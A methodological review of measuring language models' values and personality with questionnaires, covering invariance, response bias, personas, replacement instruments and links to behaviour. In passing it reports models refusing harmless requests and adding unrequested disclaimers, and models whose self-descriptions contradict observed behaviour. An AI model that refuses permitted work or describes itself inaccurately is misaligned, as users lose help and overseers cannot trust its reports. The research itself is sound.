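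If a researcher tells a model to play someone who always defers to elders, its respect for authority should go up, and so should its score on a good questionnaire. This is compatible with invariance as long as the persona affects the answers only through the trait. The diagnostic can check this on a questionnaire with reverse-keyed items, but the MFQ-30 has none. One of Costa and colleagues' personas lowered the MFQ-30 scores on most of the foundations, and the diagnostic can't distinguish between two possible explanations. The character may have cared less about morality in general, or the model may have chosen lower numbers for that character whatever the item said.

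Personas can also make answers less coherent. Shu and colleagues found that adding a persona lowered the average consistency between answers to statements and to their opposites, even when the prompt said only "You are a normal person". Consistency tended to improve only on traits related to the persona, such as extraversion for an outgoing character. In Tosato and colleagues' study, answers were more stable under a Buddhist monk persona than under the default assistant, and less stable under a persona with schizophrenia. These results are a reason to test the items under each persona before comparing personas. A fall in consistency counts against using the questionnaire for that comparison.

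A claim about a model's own values is harder to defend if its questionnaire scores change easily. Suppose a company reports that its chatbot is high in benevolence, and telling the chatbot to act as a ruthless executive lowers the score by two points. This does not refute the claim, since the chatbot did as it was told. But if the score also falls by a point when the answer options are listed in reverse order, the claim fails, because reversing the options does not ask the chatbot to play a different character.

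### Which prompts a claim about default values must cover

Researchers should test invariance across prompts that a reasonable user would regard as asking the same question. Prompts that differ only in their option symbols clearly qualify, while a prompt that adds a detailed persona does not. A short role instruction is harder to classify. Xie and colleagues told models to answer as a test-taker to overcome refusals, but Plisiecki and colleagues' instruction to answer as a typical human removed much of the variation between models. Researchers should therefore decide beforehand whether such an instruction counts as neutral, and report the results without it.

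| Choice | Versions to include |
|---|---|
| Option labels | Numbers, letters, and the answer words alone |
| Scale direction | Both orders of the options, and both directions of the number codes |
| Item wording | The original and several paraphrases |
| Task instruction | Several wordings of the same request |
| Conversation | One item per conversation, and the whole questionnaire in several random orders |
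| Role | None, and a minimal one if refusals are common |

Trying every combination takes many runs, but a researcher can draw a random combination for each run and use the same combinations for every model. Suppose model A scores 0.3 points higher than model B on benevolence, averaged over 20 such prompts, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.4 between prompts. The standard error is 0.4 / √20 = 0.09, so A scores higher on average over neutral prompts of this kind. But if the differences are roughly normally distributed, B will score higher under about 23% of the prompts, so a study that used only one prompt could report the opposite ranking.

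Even a difference that holds under every prompt could come from response bias. Meyer and colleagues found a link between keying and consistency in all ten of their prompting conditions.

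## Replacing a human questionnaire that fails

When a human questionnaire does not work for language models, a researcher can reword its items, build new items from real conversations, infer values from a model's ordinary text, ask for rankings instead of ratings, or derive an instrument from models' own answers. As with the original, the replacement's structure should hold in new models, languages and prompts, and its scores should predict what a model does.

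### Rewording the items

As Zierahn and colleagues' Big Five results showed, items can suit a model and still fail to separate the traits.

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Woojung Song and colleagues suspected that models give similar answers to the items of a scale partly because the wording reveals what the scale measures. They rewrote all 84 items of the PVQ-40 and BFI-44 to hide the trait while keeping the scoring direction. For example, "is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going when others have nothing left to say.

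Eight open-weight models answered both versions. On the BFI-44, the share of variance in item scores that the items' traits explained fell from 0.49 to 0.24, and random trait labels would explain 0.09. On the PVQ-40, the share fell from 0.53 to 0.43, and random labels would explain 0.23. The drop was clear for personality (p = .004) but less certain for values (p = .078).

Song and colleagues also compared four models before and after instruction training. Training raised the explained share from 0.42 to 0.61 on the original PVQ-40 items, but it stayed at 0.45 on the reworded items. This suggests that trained models respond to recognisable value words. But the reworded items are vaguer, so they may be worse measures of their traits. Giving both versions to people would show how much of the lower share on the reworded items comes from that.

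### Items built from real questions

Han and colleagues built Value Portrait, a set of questions and replies, and used human data to determine what each item measures. They took 104 questions from chats with language models and from advice forums and columns, and GPT-4o wrote five varied replies to each. About 46 people rated how similar each of the 520 replies was to their own thoughts, and also completed the PVQ-21. For example, the researchers labeled a reply a benevolence item if people with high benevolence scores tended to identify with it.

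Han and colleagues had good reason not to label the items themselves. When they tested samples from two existing datasets with their method, only 5% and 10% of the items matched the values that annotators or models had assigned to them.

Han and colleagues' own labels are also uncertain. They counted a link between a reply and a value if the correlation was beyond ±0.3 and significant at the 5% level. With 46 raters, about 4% of unrelated pairs would pass by chance, or about 220 of the 5,200 pairs (520 replies × 10 values). They found 549 links, so as many as 40% could be false. Song and colleagues, who share several members with the Value Portrait team, found that the labels are informative as a whole. They estimated the links from four-fifths of the raters and found that the remaining fifth preferred replies that matched their own questionnaire profiles.

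Value Portrait also has no reverse-keyed items, because it scores each value only on replies that correlate positively with it. Song and colleagues count 286 positive links, so about 260 of the 549 links must be negative. Researchers could use the negatively correlated replies as reverse-keyed items to check for response bias.

The alphas for models' ratings ranged from 0.76 for tradition to 0.96 for power. These are less impressive than they look, because the 286 links give each value about 29 items on average. With 29 items, an average inter-item correlation of only 0.10 gives an alpha of 0.76.

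When Han and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to value benevolence, its benevolence score rose by 0.11, but its security score rose by 1.08. They concluded that GPT-4o lacks a deep understanding of benevolence. But the benevolence items may measure something different in GPT-4o than in people, which would be a failure of invariance. GPT-4o may also have had little room to score higher, since most models already put benevolence near the top.

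### Reading values from free text

Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, removed the rating scale altogether. Their method, Generative Psychometrics for Values, has three steps:

1. GPT-3.5 Turbo splits a text into short statements that express an attitude, such as a wish to do well in an exam.
2. ValueLlama, a version of Llama 3 8B that they trained for this purpose, judges whether each statement is relevant to a value and whether it supports or opposes it. The score is the probability of support minus the probability of opposition. For example, 0.90 for support and 0.05 for opposition gives 0.85.
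3. The scores for each value are averaged over all the statements in which it is relevant.

On 200 test items about values that it had not seen in training, ValueLlama judged relevance correctly 90.0% of the time and direction 91.5% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo scored 79.8% and 87.5%.

Ye and colleagues then applied the method to answers from 17 language models. Four pairs of values from different theories that ought to be related, such as individualism and self-direction, correlated at 0.57 on average with the new method and 0.21 with questionnaires. With questionnaires, almost all the correlations among Schwartz's ten values were also positive, as they would be under response bias, and centring did not restore the circular pattern Schwartz's theory predicts. The new method came closer to that pattern.

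This structure may come from ValueLlama. Ye and colleagues suggest that it has learned how values relate and that this makes its scores coherent. If it marks most statements that favour benevolence as also favouring universalism, the two values will correlate across the 17 models even when nothing in the models' behaviour connects them.

Ye and colleagues applied the method to 791 blogs written by people and compared the results with an established dictionary-based count of value-related words. Scores for the same broad value correlated at only 0.04 to 0.09. They argue that the dictionary doesn't account for context, which is plausible, but such weak correlations give little support to either measure.

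With this method, invariance also depends on the model that reads the text. If ValueLlama interprets a long, formatted answer differently from a short one, models that write differently will get different scores for the same values. Contreras, an independent researcher whose instrument is described below, found this kind of bias in three other language models used as judges. Their wordiness ratings correlated at 0.87 with answer length, compared with 0.44 for human raters. To test ValueLlama for this bias, researchers would need to have people rate a sample of statements from each of the 17 models, then check whether ValueLlama's errors are similar for all of them.

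### Ranking statements instead of rating them

Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, used Q-sorting, in which respondents must rank statements against each other. They wrote 140 moral statements covering Schwartz's 19 values. Thirty-five people sorted the statements into nine columns of fixed size, with eight in the top column and 28 in the middle. Twelve models ranked the same statements from first to last, and a program placed them in the columns by rank. Each model did this ten times at each of two temperatures, for 240 sorts in total.

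The human sorts fell into three groups, which Zheng and colleagues called empathic protection, civic decency, and liberty and accountability. Leaving out any one person barely changed these groups. They then compared the relative arrangement of statements in the human and model sorts. One measure of similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match, ranged from 0.04 to 0.37 across the models. It was undefined for two Qwen models, which produced the same ranking every time, and for one Gemini model at a temperature of 0.

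The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because the human arrangement comes from differences between 35 people, while each model's arrangement comes from differences between ten runs of the same prompt, which are mostly sampling noise. Q-sorting looks for respondents who rank the statements alike, so a study could avoid this problem by treating the 12 models as the respondents and comparing their rankings of the 140 statements. Zheng and colleagues came closer to this in a secondary check that correlated each model's average ranking with the three human patterns. The best match for each model and temperature had a median correlation of 0.14 and never exceeded 0.33. This is better evidence that these models' priorities differ from those of the 35 people.

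The rankings also depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the original prompt and a paraphrase, with three runs of each. At a temperature of 0, the average rankings under the two prompts correlated at 0.10. Single runs of GPT-5.1 with the same prompt correlate at only 0.48. But averages of three such runs should correlate at 3 × 0.48 / (1 + 2 × 0.48) = 0.73, so noise explains only a small part of the change. The researchers tested the paraphrase only on GPT-5.1, whose runs were the least consistent of the 12 models.

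### An instrument derived from models' answers

The new items in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* cover behaviours that human questionnaires leave out, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Contreras listed 12 such behaviours and wrote 20 statements and five scenarios for each, giving 300 items. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

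Contreras then ran an exploratory factor analysis on the 240 statements, weighting the runs so that each model counted once. It produced five factors, which kept 100 of the statements:

- **Responsiveness:** adapting to the user and engaging with the request.
- **Deference:** staying within the request and withholding judgement.
- **Guardedness:** caution, and refusing ambiguous requests.
- **Boldness:** original and opinionated answers.
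- **Verbosity:** disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help.

All five had an alpha of at least 0.93. When Contreras compared the first 15 runs with the last 15, the loadings had a congruence of at least 0.957. Both halves contain the same 25 models, which answered almost identically in each, so this result does not show that the factors would appear in other models.

Contreras also repeated the analysis 17 times, leaving out one developer each time. Between 90% and 100% of the statements stayed on their original factor. However, 13 developers contributed only one model, so most of these repetitions removed only one of the 25 models. Leaving out the four OpenAI models lowered the congruence for verbosity to 0.61.

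A confirmatory model also fitted poorly, with a CFI of 0.53, or 0.65 when every statement could load on every factor. Contreras treats poor fit as typical of broad personality factors and relies on the congruence instead. Giving the 100 statements to a new set of language models would be a much better test.

### Stable rankings as a substitute for invariance

GYROval, a September 2026 benchmark by Didenko and colleagues, tests whether models keep the same order when the conditions change, without trying to establish that their scores are comparable. Each item is a short scenario with two defensible actions that represent opposite ends of a value dimension. The two dimensions run from sacred to secular values and from obedient to emancipative values. A model's score is the proportion of its choices that fall at one end.

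The 224 scenarios combine seven topics, eight narrower values and four roles, such as advising someone or judging another person's behaviour. Twenty models answered them in English, and the 11 models tested in Russian also answered the English version at a second temperature. To measure agreement between rankings, Didenko and colleagues use Kendall's W, which is 1 when the orders are identical. For two rankings without ties,

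W = (1 + rank correlation) / 2

so unrelated rankings average 0.5. They therefore compared each result with the values produced by shuffled rankings. Agreement was higher than chance across roles, topics and temperatures, as it was across the two languages, although absolute scores sometimes shifted by more than 20% of the scale.

They justify this choice partly by citing the dispute over whether the human index of emancipative values needs strict invariance. They advise researchers to report scores together with the mix of topics and roles that produced them.

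When models rank in the same order in each language, a researcher can compare the models within a language, but not necessarily one model's scores between languages. Suppose model A scores 0.60 and model B 0.50 on a secularism scale in English, and they score 0.40 and 0.30 in Russian. The researcher can report that A is more secular than B in both languages. But the translation could have caused both scores to fall by 0.20, so the researcher cannot conclude that either model is less secular in Russian.

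Response bias can also keep a ranking stable. Didenko and colleagues could identify which option counted towards the score in 141 items, and it was the second option in 129 of them. They kept the options in the same order throughout the main study. A model that always chose the second option would score 0.91 on those items in any language and role, and would stay near the top of every ranking. The researchers acknowledge that a preference for one position would add a constant to a model's score. Their pilot found no substantial order effect, but they did not record its size, and they plan to repeat the test with the options in both orders.

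### Which replacements have faced an invariance test

None of these researchers reports a multi-group invariance test of their instrument across models or languages. The table shows the closest checks they reported.

| Instrument | New models | Other languages | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded PVQ-40 and BFI-44 | None | None | None |
| Value Portrait | None | None; English only | Averages over six prompts |
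| Generative Psychometrics for Values | None | None; English only | None |
| Q-sort of 140 statements | None | None; English only | One paraphrase with one model, which changed the ranking |
| Contreras's statements | Analysis repeated without each developer | None | None; one fixed prompt |
| GYROval | None | Rankings compared in English and Russian for 11 models | Rankings compared across roles and temperatures; option order fixed |

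### Do the scores predict behaviour?

A questionnaire can be useful without a clear factor structure if its scores predict what a model does. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, tested this for human questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral foundations. They gave them to 17 models and paired each with a realistic task:

- **Sexism:** the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted words linked to gender stereotypes.
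- **Racism:** the models recommended neighbourhoods to users who differed only in race, and the researchers measured how much better-off the areas suggested to white users were.
- **Morality:** the models gave advice on dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged whether the advice upheld each moral foundation.

The questionnaires looked reasonable when compared only with each other. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores, as people do (rank correlation 0.47), and two other expected correlations also had the right sign. But with 17 models, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.48 to be significant, so none of the three is firm evidence alone. Rephrasing the items changed most models' answers no more than it changed the answers of 150 people. Reversing the answer options changed models' answers more, and Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19% of the sexism items.

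The questionnaires did not predict behaviour. Correlations between questionnaire and task scores were weakly positive or negative. For sexism and racism they were negative, so models that showed more bias in the tasks tended to get lower prejudice scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored low on sexism but filled its reference letters for women with words about warmth and generosity. Jung and colleagues suggest that direct questions about women or race trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter does not.

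The study used only one task per questionnaire and compared 16 models, after excluding one that could not follow the task instructions. A noisy task would correlate weakly with even a good questionnaire, so the results for morality are hard to interpret. However, noise would not produce a strong negative correlation.

Contreras's study lets us estimate how much noise matters. It also tests whether the problem lies in using human traits, because its statements describe what language models do. Each of the 25 models answered 20 ordinary requests five times, and 151 people rated a sample of the answers on the five factors. The reliability column shows how consistently different raters ranked the models.

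| Factor | Correlation of self-report with human ratings | Reliability of the human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.31 |

The average correlation between models' questionnaire scores and people's ratings was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. A perfect questionnaire could reach at most 0.79 for guardedness and 0.56 for verbosity, the square roots of the ratings' reliabilities. Raters agreed well about which models were cautious, so the guardedness result is good evidence that models' descriptions of their own caution are uninformative. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

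Verbosity may be an exception, but with only 25 models its confidence interval includes zero, and self-reported verbosity barely predicted the number of words in the answers (0.12). Contreras notes that 20 requests may not have brought out all the behaviours, so a larger set could reveal stronger relationships.

Contreras also had three language models rate the answers. For responsiveness, self-report correlated at 0.53 with these ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings of the same behaviour. The difference was significant (p = .04), though this was one of several uncorrected tests. A researcher who validated a questionnaire only against language models could therefore conclude that it works when human ratings would not support that conclusion. The same risk applies to any method in which one model rates another's values.

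Song and colleagues compared questionnaires with the probabilities that models assign to the Value Portrait replies. Two versions of the PVQ ranked a model's values similarly (average correlation 0.74), but the PVQ-40 and the reply probabilities agreed much less (0.31). Giving a model a persona, such as an older or a right-wing person, moved its PVQ-40 scores in roughly the directions found in European survey data (average similarity 0.60), but did not move its reply probabilities in those directions (−0.03).

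Reply probabilities are an imperfect measure of behaviour. Each added word lowers a text's probability, so a longer reply scores lower whatever values it expresses. The gap between the two measures remained when Song and colleagues adjusted for length. GPT-4o wrote all the replies, so a model might still assign one a low probability because of its style. But Didenko and colleagues describe a similar gap on STONIC, a benchmark that presents scenarios in several formats. Models' PVQ-40 answers had a median rank correlation of only 0.04 with the values in their free-text responses to situations, based on 14 comparisons.

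Generative Psychometrics for Values has the best reported result on prediction. Ye and colleagues used value scores from free text and from questionnaires to predict which models were safer according to SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark. The free-text scores were right 85.6% of the time and the questionnaire scores 56.7%. However, the free text came from answers to 100 prompts taken from the benchmark's own dataset. If a model gives dangerous advice in those answers, its value scores will reflect that, and it will also do badly on the benchmark. The questionnaire scores were not based on such answers, so the comparison favours free text. Ye and colleagues also report each method's best result across several theories of value, which makes the accuracies higher than they would be on new models. A stricter test would measure values from answers to everyday questions and then predict safety in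 models that were not used to choose the theory.

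## Deciding which comparisons to report

Neither the human questionnaires nor their replacements have passed every check on language models, so a researcher must decide how much evidence to require before publishing a comparison. Survey researchers disagree about this even when the respondents are people.

### The dispute over cross-national surveys

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Invariance?*, argue that a scale can fail an invariance test for purely arithmetical reasons. Answer scales have a lowest and a highest option, so people in a country whose average is near the top have less room to differ than people in a country whose average is in the middle. This changes how strongly the items vary together. It would happen in any culture, so a failed test does not show that people understood the items differently.

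Suppose people in two countries all answer an item the same way. They choose the number from 1 to 6 that matches their trait level, or 6 if the trait is higher than that. In country A, trait levels of 3, 4 and 5 are equally common, so the answers are 3, 4 and 5, and the loading (the slope of the best-fitting line) is 1. In country B, the levels are 5, 6 and 7, so the answers are 5, 6 and 6, and the loading is only 0.5. Metric invariance fails, although everyone understands the item the same way.

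Welzel and colleagues also argue that such failures do little harm, citing the index of emancipative values, which in their analysis still relates to other variables as theory predicts. Welzel and Inglehart (2015) had already claimed in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* that an index's items can be unrelated among individuals while its national averages are strongly linked to other features of countries. They wanted researchers to judge a construct mainly by these links.

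Rudnev (2016) rejected this conclusion in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?* He reports that when he and Hermann Dülmer tried to test a related index across countries, his models did not converge because there was too much non-invariance. Welzel replied, in a response Rudnev (2016) published as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, that tests of internal coherence lead scholars to discard constructs that have important links to what they should predict.

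The disagreement is partly about what kind of measure the index is. The one-factor model describes a reflective measure, in which a trait causes the answers, so the items should vary together. In a formative measure, the items define the construct, as income and education might define social status, and they need not vary together. Standard factor models therefore cannot be used to judge a formative measure's quality, as Sokolov (2021) explains in *Comparability of Formative Measures*. Two countries can also reach the same score in different ways. If one scores 0.8 on autonomy and 0.4 on equality, and the other scores the reverse, both average 0.6 and count as equally emancipative.

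Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, object that Welzel and colleagues give too little theoretical reason for treating values as formative and do not discuss how this makes an instrument harder to validate. They also point out that factor models for ordered answers can account for the ends of a scale. In the example above, such a model could show that people in both countries start to answer 6 at the same trait level. Their most important objection is that correlations with other variables cannot replace invariance, because those correlations can themselves depend on whether the scores are comparable. They give two examples in which violating invariance substantially distorts the conclusions.

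In *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, Fischer, Poortinga and colleagues concede that multi-group CFA can mislead when the data violate its assumptions. But they also present simulations and survey data in which bias affects the correlations used to validate a measure.

Welzel and colleagues, in their rejoinder *Against the Mainstream* (2023), call the usual signs of non-invariance "inconclusive" when group averages differ widely. This is a reasonable criticism of treating a failed test as proof that people understood the items differently. But an inconclusive test leaves the question open, and comparing averages still assumes equal intercepts or thresholds. Their evidence that violations are harmless comes from a single index.

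### Do the arguments apply to language models?

The arithmetic argument applies well to language models, because they often give nearly all their answers at one end of the scale. If one model mostly answers 5 or 6 and another mostly answers 4, a failed linear test is weak evidence that the items work differently in the two models.

But the ends of the scale also distort the averages. In the two-country example, the average trait levels in A and B are 4 and 6, but the average answers are 4 and 5.67, which shrinks the gap from 2 to 1.67. So a researcher who attributes a failed test to the scale still can't treat the difference in average answers as the difference in trait levels. A model with thresholds can correct for this if the answers vary, but not if every answer is a 6.

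A laboratory could also define its benevolence score as a formative index, the total of certain answers, but the result would then depend on which items it chose. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, a position paper by Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), makes a similar point about MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that includes 303 chemistry questions and 1,763 law questions. Suppose that model A answers 90% of the law questions and 50% of the chemistry questions correctly, while model B answers 80% and 100%. On the two subjects combined, A scores 84% and B scores 83%. The total is a fair summary of performance on these questions, but it is a poor reason to call A more intelligent.

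Checking a score against external measures is harder for language models than for countries. Researchers can compare a country's values index with measures of democracy, but there is no agreed equivalent for a model's benevolence. Didenko and colleagues cite Shen and colleagues, who found correlations of only about 0.1 to 0.3 between models' values and their ratings of related actions, and Kovač and colleagues, who found correlations below 0.3 with behaviour in a donation task.

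Lin describes a more encouraging result. Ma and colleagues adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how strongly respondents associate words with good or bad things, to measure models' sentiment towards neutral words. The results correlated above 0.85 with the sentiment of text the models wrote. However, both measures concern the tone of words, so they are much closer to each other than a benevolence questionnaire is to kind behaviour.

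Correlations with outside measures can also mislead when a questionnaire lacks invariance. Suppose that five successive models all have a benevolence of 4.0, but their response bias rises from 0 to 0.8 in steps of 0.2. Their scores on a forward-keyed scale are 4.0, 4.2, 4.4, 4.6 and 4.8. If the models' safety also rises in equal steps, for unrelated reasons, their benevolence scores will correlate perfectly with safety. A researcher who relied on this correlation would conclude that the questionnaire works.

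Didenko and colleagues rank models without establishing invariance, and they did not collect an outside criterion, which Welzel proposes as a substitute for invariance. Their data therefore support their claims about stable rankings, but not claims about how secular or emancipative a model is.

### Should researchers give human tests to models at all?

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to replace human tests with tests designed for AI. They argue that a test's items and scoring are calibrated on a particular population, and that nobody would give young children the SAT, an exam for older teenagers. Some human traits, such as anxiety, may be meaningless for models. They also warn that describing models in human terms encourages misplaced trust and could help companies shift blame onto their models.

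They acknowledge that the new tests will be hard to develop. Researchers have not agreed on what a representative sample of models would be, or how a test could stay valid while models change so quickly. The replacement instruments described earlier have the same problems.

Sühr and colleagues take a less absolute position than their paper's title suggests, because they would accept a human construct given substantial evidence that it applied to models. Zierahn and colleagues similarly object to adopting human constructs without validation.

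Lin describes how researchers could adapt and validate a human questionnaire. They would keep the trait's role in psychological theory but remove anything that assumes a body or a life history. They would ask about observable behaviour instead of inner states, and would reword the published items, since a model may remember them. The new questionnaire would share little wording with the original. So in practice Lin and Sühr et al. both want new items, and they differ mainly over whether to start from a human trait.

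Another option is to use human questionnaires only to simulate people. The persona studies are the best evidence for this use, and the objection about populations is weaker because the trait belongs to the people the model simulates. Lin still sets a high standard of evidence, expecting simulated answers to reproduce people's averages, spread, factor structure and correlations with other variables.

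The evidence so far supports using human questionnaires to study how well models portray people, and reporting a model's answers without inferring traits from them. It doesn't yet support describing a model's own personality or values in human terms.

### What each claim needs

The table shows the evidence that a researcher needs for five common claims.

| Claim | Level of invariance | Other checks | Weaker claim if a check fails |
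|---|---|---|---|
| This model answers this item this way | None | Repeated runs; different option orders and labels; refusal rate | The model gave this answer in 14 of 20 runs of this prompt |
| Model A scores higher than model B | None for the score itself; scalar or threshold if the claim is about the trait | Same items and neutral prompts for both; balanced keying | A scored higher than B under this prompt |
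| The model's values differ by language | Scalar or threshold across the languages | A second translation; a paraphrase of the original; reverse-keyed items | The model's scores differ between these two versions of the questionnaire |
| Training changed a value | Scalar or threshold between the versions before and after training | Versions that differ only in that training; balanced keying; a change in behaviour | Training changed the model's answers to this questionnaire |
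| The model is more benevolent than people | Scalar or threshold between the model and people | People's answers to the same items in the same format; balanced keying; behaviour | The model chose higher options than people did on these items |

Even a claim about a single item needs repeated runs. Wightman and colleagues asked ten models each question 20 times and used the most common answer. Claude Opus 4.6 gave uniform answers to 77% of the questions and DeepSeek V4 to only 15%. On average, about five of DeepSeek V4's 20 answers to a question differed from its most common one. Refusal rates ranged from 0.8% for Mistral Large to 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers published these figures with the alignment scores, so readers can see how much variation is lost by using only the most common answer.

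A researcher who compares only two models has to test scalar invariance with personas as respondents. If the test passes, the items work alike when the two models portray people. This supports a claim about the models' default states but does not prove it.

### A worked case

Suppose a laboratory gives the PVQ-RR to a new model and its predecessor. On the six benevolence items, all forward-keyed and rated from 1 to 6, the predecessor averages 4.4 and the new model 4.9. The laboratory wants to announce that the new model is more benevolent. It should first run the checks that take the least work, because a failure may make the more demanding ones unnecessary.

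A comparison between two models should begin by running both again with identical prompts and settings, because an old score may come from a different prompt or an earlier version of the model. With 25 runs per model and a standard deviation of 0.3 between runs, the difference between the two mean scores has a standard error of 0.3 × √(2/25) = 0.085, so a gap of 0.5 is far larger than sampling noise.

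The laboratory should also say whether it chose benevolence before seeing the results. The PVQ-RR measures 19 values, and if none had changed, about one of the 19 comparisons would still be significant at the 5% level. Lin recommends naming the main comparisons in advance and correcting for their number. The Holm correction, for example, would require a p-value below 0.05 / 19 = 0.0026 for the most significant of the 19. If the difference in benevolence is not significant after correction, the laboratory can report only that it found no reliable difference in benevolence scores.

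Next, the laboratory should repeat the comparison with about 20 combinations of neutral wordings, labels and option orders. If the gap still averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between prompts, its standard error is 0.07 and the new model reliably scores higher. But if the gap is 0.5 in the standard option order and −0.1 in the reversed order, the laboratory may write that "the new model scored higher in one option order but not in the other", but should not mention a change in values.

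A stable gap could still come from response bias, so the laboratory needs reverse-keyed benevolence items that it has validated in people. Suppose it adds six, and the predecessor's raw average on them is 2.4. If the new model averages 2.7, the forward-keyed mean has risen by 0.5 and the reverse-keyed mean by 0.3. The trait has therefore risen by (0.5 − 0.3) / 2 = 0.1 and the bias by (0.5 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.4. The laboratory may write that "the new model tends to choose higher options regardless of an item's content, which accounts for most of the increase". If the new model averages 1.9, the trait has risen by 0.5 and the bias has not changed, so the laboratory can continue.

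A laboratory without reverse-keyed items can at least centre the scores by subtracting each model's average over all 57 items. If the raw benevolence score rose by 0.5 and that average rose by 0.4, the centred increase is only 0.1. Whatever the centred increase, the laboratory should tell readers that the raw increase could reflect benevolence, response bias or both.

The invariance test comes next. The laboratory draws 600 personas from one pool, randomly assigns 300 to each model, and fits a multi-group model with thresholds, including the reverse-keyed items. There are three main outcomes:

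- **The factor model does not fit.** The laboratory should report the items separately and avoid the word "benevolence" for their average.
- **One item works differently.** Suppose that the new model more readily agrees with an item about being dependable, perhaps because its training taught it to describe itself as reliable. In the default state, that item rose by 1.5 and the other five forward-keyed items by 0.3 each, so the average rose by (1.5 + 5 × 0.3) / 6 = 0.5. The laboratory should report the 0.3 and explain why it left out the other item.
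- **The thresholds are equal.** The laboratory may write that "the new model scores 0.5 points higher on benevolence, and we found no sign that the items work differently in the two models".

To claim more than a difference in questionnaire scores, the laboratory must test behaviour. It could choose beforehand several tasks in which a model can be more or less considerate, and ask people to rate how considerate the replies are without knowing which model wrote them. If the ratings do not differ, the laboratory may write that "the new model describes itself as more benevolent, but we found no difference in its behaviour". If the new model's replies are rated more considerate, it may write that "the new model scored higher on benevolence and was more considerate in these tasks".

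Agreement between the questionnaire and one behavioural comparison is weak evidence that the questionnaire predicts behaviour, since the two would agree half the time by chance. Testing whether it predicts behaviour would require many more models. The laboratory also cannot credit a training method for a difference between models unless the models differ only in that method. To claim that the new model is more benevolent than people, the laboratory would need human answers to the same items and a new invariance test.
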